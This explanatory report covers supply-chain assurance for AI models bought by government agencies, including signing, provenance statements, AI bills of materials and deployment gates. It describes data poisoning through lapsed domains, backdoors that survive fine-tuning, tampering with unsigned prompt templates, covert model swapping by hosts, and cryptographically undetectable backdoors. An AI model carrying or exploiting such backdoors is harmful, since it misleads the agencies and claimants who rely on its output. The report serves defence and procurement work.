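# Supply-chain assurance for AI components in government systems

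## The parts of a government AI system and who supplies them

Supply-chain assurance is the work of finding out where a product's parts came from, whether anyone altered them on the way, and whether they are safe to use. Governments that buy artificial intelligence (AI) need it, as they do with other software, because they depend on parts that other people made. Assurance is harder for AI because much of what an AI system does depends on numbers that training produced, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code.

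An AI system also has many makers. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, sort the software into four layers: the pipelines that gather data, the software that trains models, the programs that join a model to other components and run it, and the build systems and drivers that the other layers share. Artefacts pass between these layers. An artefact is any separate part of an AI system that someone can deliver, copy or change, such as a dataset, a file of model weights, a code library or a standing instruction to the model.

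### A benefits agency buys a letter-drafting assistant

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that drafts letters to claimants. Firm A, a model developer, has trained a general-purpose language model and posted it on a public repository, a website from which anyone can download models. Firm B downloads the model and trains it further on benefits correspondence. Firm C compresses B's version so that it runs on cheaper machines. Firm D, the integrator, combines C's version with instructions, software and a collection of benefits rules, and sells the result to the agency. Firm E runs the finished assistant in its data centre. If the agency has a contract only with D, it may never have heard of C.

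| Artefact | What it is | Who supplies it here |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text from which the base model learned | A, largely from the public web |
| Fine-tuning data | A smaller set of examples for one task | B, using old letters from the agency |
| Weights | The learned numbers inside the model | A; B and C then change them |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that adjusts a base model | B, if it trains one |
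| System prompt | Instructions that precede every user's request | D |
| Code libraries | Ready-made software, often thousands of packages | Open-source projects; D and E choose among them |
| Retrieval store | Documents that the system searches before it answers | D builds it; the agency adds new rules |
| Agent tools | Connections through which the model acts on other systems, such as a case-record lookup | D |
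| Serving software | The program that loads the weights and handles requests | E |
| Chips | Processors, with their drivers and firmware | Manufacturers, through E |

The agency is also a supplier, since it provides both the old letters and the current rules. A list of parts doesn't show which ones must be used together. An adapter works properly only with the exact version of the base model on which B trained it. A retrieval store works only with the program that turned its documents into searchable numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus found that no standard dependency file records these pairings. If D replaces one half of a pair, the assistant keeps running and produces plausible letters based on less relevant rules.

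### What each firm does to the model

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts until a model produces the output its developer wants. B fine-tunes the model by starting from A's weights and continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples. B can adjust all of A's weights, or leave them unchanged and train an adapter that works alongside them.

C compresses, or quantises, the model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe how this works in GGUF, a common file format for models that people run on their own machines. The compressor divides the weights into blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number. The serving software later multiplies this number by the scale to recover roughly the original weight. Four bits allow only sixteen whole numbers. If a block has a scale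 of 0.02, a weight of 0.097 becomes the number 5 and comes back as 0.10. Small errors like this occur throughout the file, so C's model can behave differently from B's, though it often keeps the same name.

A's model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters. A has not published the model's training data or training code. According to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, open-weight models made up over half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build) in April 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall a released model and that fine-tuning can bypass its built-in safeguards. B could bypass them this way by accident or on purpose.

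A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The assistant might draft correct letters for months, then misstate an appeal deadline whenever a certain phrase occurs in the claimant's file. An attacker can create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training data to change how the model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a practical version. Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. NIST also cites experiments in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. A backdoor from A's training may therefore remain even if B works on the model honestly.

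### Origin, integrity and security

A buyer can ask three questions about any artefact. The first is about origin: who made it, from what inputs and by what steps. The record of this is the artefact's provenance. The second is about integrity: whether the artefact is exactly what its producer released, with no unrecorded change. The third is about security: whether it is safe to use, or contains malicious code, an exploitable flaw or a backdoor. Suppliers and buyers easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another, partly because the best available tools check integrity.

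Two of those tools, hashes and digital signatures, come up often. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. If A publishes the hash of its weights and B computes the same hash after downloading them, B has the file that A published. A digital signature also shows who signed the file. A uses a secret key to sign the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber agencies of seven governments, says in its guidelines for AI inventories that a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

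Suppose an intruder enters A's training cluster and plants a backdoor in the model before training finishes. A does not notice and signs the weights. B downloads them and confirms that the hash matches and the signature is valid. These checks correctly show that the file came from A and has not changed since release, but the model still has a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus describe nearly the same case. They add that an investigator can sometimes check ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing the hashes, but cannot check a model this way by retraining it. The order of the processors' arithmetic varies from run to run, so two untampered runs of the same procedure give different weights, and a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

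The same limit applies to data. New Zealand's NCSC and the cyber agencies of seven other countries warn in their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), that hashes and signatures verify a dataset only against its source, so they cannot reveal changes made before publication.

C can sign its compressed file to show that C produced it, but the signature cannot show that C started from B's weights or that it did nothing except compress them. To establish that, a third party would have to repeat the compression and get the same file, bit for bit. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 GGUF repositories with the most downloads in August 2026, and none of the 198 that fell within their study recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The item most often missing was the computing environment, for which the file format has no field. These gaps in the records do not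 mean that the files were bad, or that nobody could reproduce them by trying likely settings. Even a successful repetition would not show that a file is secure, because if the weights C received already contained a backdoor, an honest compression would carry it over, and the third party's repetition would too.

Signatures can also cover too little of a system. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines the common practice of signing the weights or the packaged program but not the templates that wrap a user's request before it reaches the model. An attacker can then edit a template to change what the assistant does without touching any signed file. The paper proposes signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the system runs, which stops this attack. For the benefits agency, that would mean a signature covering D's templates and settings as well as C's file.

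If the agency's staff try a thousand sample cases and find no fault in the letters, they have some evidence that the model is secure, but only weak evidence against a backdoor whose trigger isn't among those cases. The tests don't show where the model came from. If someone replaces the model file the next day, the results are for a model the agency no longer runs.

Opening the file does not solve these problems, because a reader cannot work out what weights do from their contents, as they could with a system prompt or a training script. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), which covers the security of AI-written software, notes that nobody can check weights entry by entry.

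### Downloaded models and hosted models

D could instead have built the assistant on a model that its developer keeps on its own servers and offers through an online interface. The agency would then have no weights file, only a model name and the text the model returned.

An agency that downloads a model can store a copy, record its hash, run the same tests on the same file a year later, and return to an old version if a new one performs worse. With a hosted model, it can do these things only if the supplier cooperates. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) explains that a hosted model's name refers to a configuration of weights, system prompts, safety filters, settings, serving software and hardware that the provider assembles when a request arrives. The provider can change any of these and keep the name. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed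 that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI traced the fault to a training update and reversed it within four days, but the label remained GPT-4o throughout. Anyone who had evaluated the model a week earlier could not tell whether the results still held.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed identifier they could find, a "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attaches to its responses. They collected 69,600 observations of six model names over two months. No name kept a stable enough configuration, not even the dated snapshots that OpenAI offers to customers who want a fixed version. The test covers only one company, and a new fingerprint may reflect a hardware change that no user would notice. But a customer cannot tell from the fingerprint whether a change is harmless or important.

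Some changes are clearly important. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates exposed users of xAI's chatbot Grok to altered system prompts. It also describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded the answers of its Claude models. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the provider can miss such faults for that long, a benefits agency is unlikely to catch one sooner by reading its own letters.

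One advantage of hosting is that when the provider finds a flaw, it can correct it for every customer at once, whereas anyone who downloaded the model has to learn of the flaw and replace the file.

The running example falls between the two cases. The weights are downloadable, so the agency can ask D for C's file and inspect it. But the letters arrive over a network from E's machines, and E might be running a different file, by mistake or to save money. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes a way to detect such swaps, points out that because the interface returns only text, a provider can profit by sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and billing for the advertised one. Having the right file therefore doesn't prove that E is using it. One possible solution is hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a report of what software it has loaded and a remote party can check that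 report.

### Which evidence answers which question

Two kinds of record are useful as evidence of origin. A signed provenance statement is a machine-readable claim about how an artefact was made, digitally signed by whoever makes it. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured inventory of a system's models, datasets, software and infrastructure. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group allows an AIBOM to name several producers for one model, so it could list both A and B, but the group's examples of producers do not include a firm that only compresses models. Because nobody can repeat a training run exactly, the record that A and B keep while they train is the only authoritative account of what they did. An agency that asks for it two years later may find that it does not exist.

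Integrity has the firmest evidence, which comes from hashes, signatures, rerunning the steps that give the same output every time, and hardware attestation of the running system. Evidence of security comes from scans for malicious code, tests of behaviour, searches for hidden triggers, independent assessment and monitoring during use, all of which can miss problems. NIST accepts that conventional scanning handles some of the risk but says poisoned models need new methods. Meanwhile, it suggests treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit the harm bad output can do. In the benefits agency, this could simply mean having a caseworker read each letter before it goes out.

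The weakest evidence on any of the three questions is self-attestation, a supplier's own written declaration that it meets a requirement, with no outside check. D might declare in good faith that its model contains no backdoors, yet have no way of knowing. High-veracity procurement (a descriptive phrase, not an official term) means buying rules that accept a supplier's claim only with evidence that the buyer or an independent party can check. Under such rules, D would have to hand over A's signed hashes, B's training record and enough detail from C for someone to repeat the compression, which it can do only if it obtained them from A, B and C.

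Public buyers seldom have guidance that goes this far. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) took two hypothetical purchases, one of AI and one of ordinary software, through the planning stage of the US Department of Defense's main procedure for buying software. The procedure covered general cybersecurity consistently but gave weak direction or none on handling training data, tracing models and deciding when to retrain them. Supplementary documents filled only part of the gap. Contracts seem no better. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) found that 3.0% of the provisions in AI contracts from three US states dealt with cybersecurity.

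A check at purchase also goes out of date. Continuous verification means repeating the checks on origin, integrity and security whenever an artefact changes and at set intervals while the system is in use. The joint guidance from New Zealand's NCSC recommends much of this: a register of approved model versions, verification and testing of each new version before use, and periodic tests after that. Changes that would prompt new checks at the benefits agency include a new release from A, another round of fine-tuning by B, an edit to D's system prompt, every batch of new rules in the retrieval store, and an update to the chip drivers on E's machines. A driver update can alter a model's output even though every file the agency paid for stays the same.

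## What signatures, provenance statements and inventories can establish

The benefits agency can check its letter-drafting assistant only if A, B and C each leave a record that outsiders can test. Engineers have published specifications for signing a model, stating how it was made, and listing the parts of the system around it. Most of these methods come from ordinary software, and some suit models better than others.

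### Signing a model step by step

A's model is a folder of files: the weights, usually split into several large pieces, a configuration file, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model reads. If A signed each file separately, B would have to collect and check many signatures, and an intruder could pair last year's configuration with this year's weights without invalidating any of them. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) treats the folder as one unit. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published it in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, explains the procedure in more detail. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service that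 OMS supports, it goes like this:

1. A's signing program computes a hash of every file in the folder. It can hash portions of a very large file separately, so that several processors share the work.
2. The program writes each file's name and hash into a list called a manifest. From the manifest it can also compute a root hash, a single fingerprint that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.
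3. A signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file beside the model, so the method works for any model format.
4. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, which accepts new entries but never alters or removes old ones.
5. Before loading the model, B checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

With Sigstore, A doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that A's training program first proves its identity through an account that A controls. Sigstore then issues a certificate for that identity, which lasts only long enough to sign one model. The log keeps the signature and the certificate, and A publishes proof of the log entry with the model, so B can still verify the signature after the certificate expires. If somebody at A reads the log, they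 can also discover that a rogue employee has signed an unauthorised model in A's name. OMS also accepts long-lived keys and company certificates, which suits organisations that don't want a public record of their releases.

B also has to specify whose signature it expects, because a stranger's signature can be valid too. IBM, which signs its Granite models with these tools, tells users to check for one named IBM identity and to make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed any files. Checking for added files matters because the manifest has no hash to compare them with. IBM still calls the feature experimental. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI.

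If A signs only when it publishes the model, an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, and A would sign the altered version. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. It also recommends that B verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. B would then detect any change made to the model in the public repository, even if attackers control the repository.

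A manifest covers only the folder's contents, so D still needs its own signed bundle for the rest of the assistant.

### Stating how an artefact was made

A's signature contains nothing about the data or the training. A needs to make a further claim about those, and in-toto, an open framework for signed claims about supply chains, provides a standard form for it. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, every statement has a subject (the name and hash of one or more artefacts), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). OMS uses the same form. According to the documentation for its software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the subject of an OMS signature is the list of files and their hashes.

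Because the subject includes a hash, a supplier can't attach one model's good test report to another model. Statements about a model can also come from people who had no part in producing it. For example, a testing laboratory could sign the assistant's score on a set of benefits questions, and the agency could check that the score belongs to the exact file D delivered.

The best-developed form of statement about production comes from SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA's draft format for provenance had fields for the type of build, the settings the customer chose, the inputs and their hashes, the identity of the builder, and the start and finish times. A build, in ordinary software, is the process that turns source code into a program that runs. The levels in SLSA's *Build* track grade how hard it is to fake the record:

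| Level | What the producer and the build platform must do | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Publish a record of who built the package, by what process and from what main input | Helps people catch mistakes, such as a release from the wrong version of the code; trivial to forge |
| Build L2 | Use a hosted build platform that writes and signs the record itself | Reveals tampering after the build; forgery takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one |
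| Build L3 | Use a platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from customers' build steps | Protects against tampering during the build; forgery takes an exploit beyond most attackers |

An attack described in SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, an analysis written for version 1.0, illustrates the difference between L2 and L3. An attacker starts a malicious build on a shared machine, waits for a legitimate build to begin, and swaps its source files. The platform's signed record then lists the original files, although the program was built from the replacements. The same could happen to B if it rented a training machine that another customer was also using. The intruder could replace the old benefits letters with other text, and the record would still list the letters.

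SLSA (2025), the project behind the levels, released version 1.2 in November 2025, adding a separate Source track for writing and reviewing code. At Level 3 of this track, the system that stores the code continuously enforces the organisation's technical controls, and Level 4 requires two people to review changes. For B, the track would cover the training script but not the letters.

SLSA was designed for software builds, so using it for a training run means treating the run as a build. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) write in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where data came from and how a model changes over its life. The abstract of an October talk at a conference run by OpenSSF (2026) describes AI models as still not covered by SLSA, in-toto or existing inventories. The formats can hold the necessary facts, but filling them in is not yet general practice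 among model suppliers.

### The chain from A to the agency

Call the root hash of A's model H1, that of B's fine-tuned model H2, and that of C's compressed model H3. Let L be the hash of the file of old letters on which B trained. If all three firms do their part, the agency has these signed claims:

| Signed by | Claim |
|---|---|
| A | We released the model with hash H1. |
| B | We made H2 by fine-tuning H1 on L, with this script and these settings. |
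| C | We made H3 by compressing H2, with this program and these settings. |

The agency works backwards from the model that D delivered, which it hashes to get H3. It looks up C's statement about H3, checks C's signature, and sees that C started from H2. It then looks up B's statement about H2, checks B's signature, and sees that the statement lists H1 and L. Finally, it checks A's signature on H1. If somebody swaps the model on D's server, the new hash will match none of the statements. If C used the wrong model by mistake, C's statement will list an input that B never signed a statement about, and the agency will notice.

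The agency can check one of the inputs itself because it supplied the letters. If B trained on the file unchanged, the agency can hash its own copy and compare the result with L. If B first removed claimants' names, as it probably should have, the hashes will differ, and B will need another statement to cover that step.

If C issues no statement, the agency has a model with hash H3 and a signed statement from B about H2, but nothing that connects the two. Hashes don't measure similarity, because changing one weight alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model does. The agency therefore cannot tell an honest compression of B's model from a compression of someone else's model with the same name. A's and B's signatures remain valid, but they cover files that the agency isn't running. An OMS signature from C on H3 would not connect H3 to H2 either. D could instead get B's model,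 compress it itself and sign a statement about the result.

If B adjusts all of A's weights, the resulting files also no longer match H1. If B trains an adapter instead, A's files stay unchanged, so the agency can check them against H1 and the adapter against B's signature. It can no longer make these checks on the combined file once someone folds the adapter into the weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a new model, and a statement about that model has to name all of its parents. Converting a model to another file format also changes the hash. CoSAI therefore asks for a new signature after every step that alters a model.

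A statement can also be missing because somebody removed it. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the model-signing project's issue tracker, the developer ralphbean argues that a model's signature should not cover the other statements about the model. If it did, a laboratory that later added a test result could invalidate the original signature. The same developer's companion post, *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, follows a model from its trainer to a public repository and on to a company, with each statement tied to the model's root hash. Keeping the statements separate from the signature makes them easy to add but also easy to delete. If someone deletes one party's statement, the model's signature still passes, and the agency will notice only if its own rules require a statement from that party.

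SLSA assigns a level to each artefact separately from its inputs, so C's compressed model could reach Build L3 even if the original model had no record. The SLSA project is drafting a Dependency track that would grade how an organisation takes in other people's components. The organisation would record what it takes in at the first level, verify identities and sign the record at the second, and prevent anyone from bringing in components by another route at the third.

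### The G7's minimum elements for an inventory

The chain describes one model. The assistant also has code libraries, a retrieval store, tools and chips, and the agency needs an AIBOM to keep track of them. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) introduced the idea that June. The group published its list of minimum elements on 12 May 2026, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

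| Cluster | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Author, version, date and signature of the inventory itself |
| System-level properties | 9 | Components, data flows, intended area of use |
| Models | 13 | Name, producer, hash, training methods, licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Content, hash, provenance, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system |
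| Security properties | 4 | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security metrics, operating performance |

The Models cluster has separate elements for the model's hash and the algorithm that produced it, so a reader can repeat the calculation. An author without access to the file should enter the hash as unknown. D has C's file and can hash it. If D had built the assistant on a hosted model, "unknown" would be the correct entry, and the agency could not use the inventory to tell whether the provider had changed the model.

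The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes a model's lineage, meaning the earlier models from which it descends, in the model's description, alongside known weaknesses and software dependencies, rather than as a separate element. A metadata element also records when one component derives largely from another. Neither entry explicitly calls for the parent's hash, so D could write "based on A's model" and leave out H1 and H2. If a researcher then found a backdoor in the model with hash H1, a search of the agency's inventories for that hash would miss the assistant.

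The entry on dataset provenance is more extensive, covering who contributed the data, how they collected it (by crawling the web, say, or under a commercial agreement), how they cleaned and labelled it, and what method produced any synthetic data. B can supply all this for the letters, but D can't supply it for A's training data because A has not published the data. The group does not say what to enter when an author cannot compute a dataset's hash.

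For vulnerabilities, the group asks for a link to a database or repository that lists known flaws and whether attackers can exploit them. A fixed link to the supplier's own security page is acceptable. An AIBOM can therefore meet the minimum without listing any vulnerabilities, in which case agency staff have to keep checking the linked page.

The person or organisation that compiles an inventory may not have made the components in it, and the group has separate elements for the inventory's author and the components' producers. D would compile and sign the assistant's AIBOM, including the entries on A's model. D's signature shows that the entries are D's, but it isn't evidence that A has confirmed them.

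The elements are voluntary. The working group writes that they create no requirements, standards or legislation, though some countries' laws may already require some of the same information. The French cyber agency ANSSI's notice of the list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that the list will probably change as the technology develops.

The group considered including an element for a system's autonomy, meaning how far it can make decisions by itself, but left it out. Although the group accepted that this information would help people judge how much damage a compromised system could do, it thought different countries might deal with autonomy in other ways, such as through safety rules. An assistant that drafts letters and one that can also stop a claimant's payments could therefore have much the same inventory. A careful reader might spot the difference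 in the description of data flows, which covers connections to outside services.

The group also states that an inventory alone does not improve security. It has to feed into other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. An AIBOM that the agency files with the contract and never opens again does not make the assistant safer.

### General inventories and file formats

An AIBOM adds to the ordinary software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a piece of software's components. The minimum content of an SBOM also changed in 2026. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* announces a new list from the US cyber agency CISA and its international partners, which replaces the US government's 2021 list. The new list applies to all software, and the Canadian notice specifically mentions AI software and software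 as a service. The G7 group treats its own elements as additions to the general ones. D would therefore need to list its thousands of code libraries under the general rules and add its models, datasets and other AI details under the G7 elements.

The G7 group doesn't prescribe a file format, but asks authors to name the one they used. The usual choices are CycloneDX and SPDX, which are both machine-readable. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) notes that both now have extensions for models, datasets and their provenance. SPDX is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, although that edition predates the format's AI extension. Cosign, a signing tool from Sigstore, supports both formats, so D can publish its inventory as a signed statement.

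A well-formed inventory file can still contain guesses. Koch describes a tool that builds a CycloneDX inventory by examining a running AI service and labels each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. With those labels, the agency could separate what D told it from what a program observed on E's machines.

### Valid signatures on false statements

Suppose C compressed a different model to save time and signed a statement that the input was H2. The agency's checks would all pass, because H3 matches, C's signature is valid, and B did sign H2. C's signature proves only that C made the claim, not that the claim is true.

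CoSAI acknowledges this. It recommends what it calls the claimant model, in which a buyer first decides whose claims to believe and then checks the signatures. If a claim turns out to be false, the buyer trusts that supplier less in future. This gives C a reason to be honest, but only if somebody is likely to discover a false claim. The agency might catch one by repeating C's compression, but it can't check B's training run that way.

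One remedy is to have someone other than B write the statement. At Build L2 and above, the hosted platform generates it, so B can't type in a false input. B still writes the training script, however, and the script could fetch a second dataset while it runs. SLSA's analysis for version 1.0 treats the listing of such inputs as "best-effort", so the second dataset might not appear. The agency would know which script ran, but someone would have to read the script to notice the extra data.

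The platform's staff are another weak point. SLSA gives the example of engineers who log in to build machines to fix problems and could use that access to change a build in progress. It advises buyers to reject a platform's records unless they trust its controls on administrators, such as audit logs and two-person approval. If B trains on its own machines, B is also the administrator, which removes the separation that makes Build L2 useful.

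Hardware can reduce this dependence on staff. *Atlas* (2025) proposes a system that records each stage of a model's life using trusted processors and public logs, and tests a prototype on two case-study pipelines. The Future of Life Institute describes a proof of concept in which a security chip ties the inputs of a fine-tuning run to its output. Such a record would make it harder for B to misreport its inputs, but it couldn't show that the inputs were safe.

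None of this helps if A is malicious. A could deliberately put a backdoor in its model and sign it, B and C could describe their own work honestly, and every statement in the chain would be true. SLSA states that it does not address producers who intentionally make harmful software. For open-source programs, SLSA can at least make malicious behaviour easier to find by pushing it into public code, but publishing a model's weights does not make such behaviour easier to find.

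### Stolen keys

A thief who copies A's long-lived signing key can sign any model as A, and B's checks will pass. Even after A discovers the theft and withdraws the key, its customers can't tell A's old signatures from the thief's unless they have independent evidence of when each was made.

CoSAI cites the SolarWinds attack as a case in which leaked keys let attackers sign malicious software. According to SLSA, however, the attackers broke into the company's build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. Attackers who can do that don't need to steal a key, because the company will sign the finished product itself. A supplier therefore has to protect both its signing keys and its build platform.

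Sigstore uses short-lived certificates, so the signer has no long-lived key to lose. An attacker who takes over the signer's account can still get a certificate, but the fraudulent signature appears in the public log, where the signer can find it. SLSA Build L3 requires the build platform to keep its signing key where customers' jobs can't reach it, so malicious code in a training script can't copy the key.

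An attacker can also edit the agency's list of accepted signers without compromising any keys. SLSA recommends that two people approve any change to such a list.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Most signatures in common use depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. Its owner could work out A's secret key from A's public key, then sign models as A without breaking into anything. Hashes are much less exposed, because the best-known general quantum attack on them only speeds up guessing, and the 256-bit hashes in a typical manifest would still be impractical to attack.

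In August 2024 NIST published two replacement signature standards designed to resist quantum attack. ML-DSA relies on a different kind of mathematical problem, and SLH-DSA relies only on hashes. The G7 group tells AIBOM producers to use an approved signature algorithm, and one of its example standards, ISO/IEC 14888-4:2024, covers another family of hash-based signatures. Signers using that family must track which one-time keys they have used, because reusing one can let an attacker forge a new signature.

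The new signatures are larger, with ML-DSA taking at least 2,420 bytes per signature compared with 64 for a common type in use now. This hardly matters for models, since one signature covers a manifest for many gigabytes of weights. The certificates and the public log are more work to convert because they depend on their own signatures.

If the agency runs the assistant for ten years, a forger with a quantum computer could eventually produce a statement that appears to date from the year of purchase. OMS keeps the signature separate from the model, so A could re-sign its old manifest with a quantum-resistant algorithm without changing the weights. B and C would also have to renew their statements, which they could do only if they were still in business.

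### Refusing to run a model without its statements

Statements protect the agency only if a missing one triggers some action. This is routine for ordinary software in some data centres. Koch points to policy tools that can block programs without the required signatures or statements from starting on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a similar tool for models. E would specify where the model is and whose signature it should have, then label the programs that need checking. The tool verifies the model before a labelled program starts and blocks the program if verification fails. Programs without the label start unchecked. The software works, but Sigstore calls it an early proof of concept and reports no trials against attackers. The tool checks only the signature on the model, so it would accept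 C's signed file even if C had never stated where the file came from. Because the check happens on E's machines, the agency has to trust E's claim that it took place, unless E provides hardware attestation.

Tan and colleagues propose a stricter gate that would check a model before anyone trains or deploys it. The gate would verify signatures and provenance statements, scan for malicious code, reject unsafe file formats, and then allow, quarantine or block the model. In their example, a team downloads a model with no signing identity, in a file format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team can then repackage it or ask for better evidence. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows suspicious network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

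This design has no test results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to try it on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from the public repository Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They also plan to count false alarms on harmless models and measure how much work quarantine creates for staff. They don't expect the gate to catch every backdoor, and they propose limits on what an admitted model can reach on the network and in the file system.

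Koch addresses a different problem, that a gate might accept the wrong kind of evidence. Each source of evidence has a fixed list of properties it can establish. If a piece of evidence is offered as proof of a property not on its source's list, the gate ignores that property or, in strict use, rejects the evidence entirely. A claim passes when the remaining properties together cover everything it requires and no evidence contradicts it. An inventory could help establish which model the assistant contains, but even a complete one couldn't establish that the letters state appeal deadlines correctly. The evidence must also match the exact version under review, so a test of last month's model wouldn't count. Koch has tested whether the published code follows these rules in prepared scenarios, and states that the tests are not evidence of safety in production.

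Of these proposals, the one presented in the October conference talk is the closest to everyday use. The talk's abstract reports an implementation in an operational pipeline that combined SLSA, Sigstore and hardware attestation into one chain of custody.

CoSAI expects buyers to deal with suppliers at different stages, some of whom only sign their files while others document every parent model. It recommends partial checks where records are incomplete. If the benefits agency used a strict gate that blocked every model with an incomplete chain, the lack of a statement from C would be enough to keep the assistant from starting. Quarantining the model would give D time to get that statement or compress B's model itself. Caseworkers would keep writing the letters by hand in the meantime.

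## What can be proved about a model's training and hidden behaviour

Even if C supplied its statement, the agency would still be trusting A, B and C's own accounts of what they did. Cryptography and recomputation can replace some of that trust with proof. Theory also shows that some backdoors would go undetected in any practical inspection of the finished model.

### Thompson's compiler

The problem is older than modern AI. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how a program can be malicious even though its source code is clean. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler, the program that turns source code into a program that runs. Whenever the altered compiler processed Unix's login program, it made the login program accept an extra password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the change, so he also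 made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into each new version of itself. He compiled this version once, installed it, and removed the alterations from the source. From then on, the clean source code produced a compromised compiler, which produced a compromised login program.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. For a model, the training script and data correspond to the source code, and the weights to the compiled program. Suppose developer B trains a model starting from developer A's weights. Even if B's script and data are clean, B's model can inherit a backdoor from A's weights, just as each of Thompson's compilers could inherit one from the compiler that built it.

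### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some models an agency cannot find a backdoor by studying the weights, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can work out how to get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering a few digits of the amount requested.

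The definition uses three procedures. *Train* is honest training and produces a model h. *Backdoor* is dishonest training and produces a model h′ and a key. *Activate* takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input on which h′ gives the opposite answer. Now let T be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, where "efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such T, the gap

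|Pr[T(h′) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]|

is negligible, so that T flags backdoored models hardly more often than clean ones. A black-box test can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. A white-box test also has the weights and the training data.

| Backdoor | Undetectable to | Models covered | What the adversary changes | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-based | Black-box tests | Any classifier | The finished model | One-way functions exist, as ordinary digital signatures already require |
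| Cosine network | White-box tests | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Only the random numbers used in training | Certain lattice problems are hard, as much quantum-resistant cryptography requires |
| ReLU network | White-box tests | Random networks with one hidden layer of a common type of unit | Only the random numbers used in training | Nobody can efficiently spot a faint pattern hidden in a few of many dimensions (the sparse PCA problem) |

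The signature-based backdoor adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature, and it takes over the output when the signature is valid. Only the key's holder can produce such an input, so testing will not find one. Someone inspecting the weights might notice the checker, which the 2022 construction does not hide. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that further training by the usual method does not change it. Fine-tuning by B would not remove a backdoor from a model built this way.

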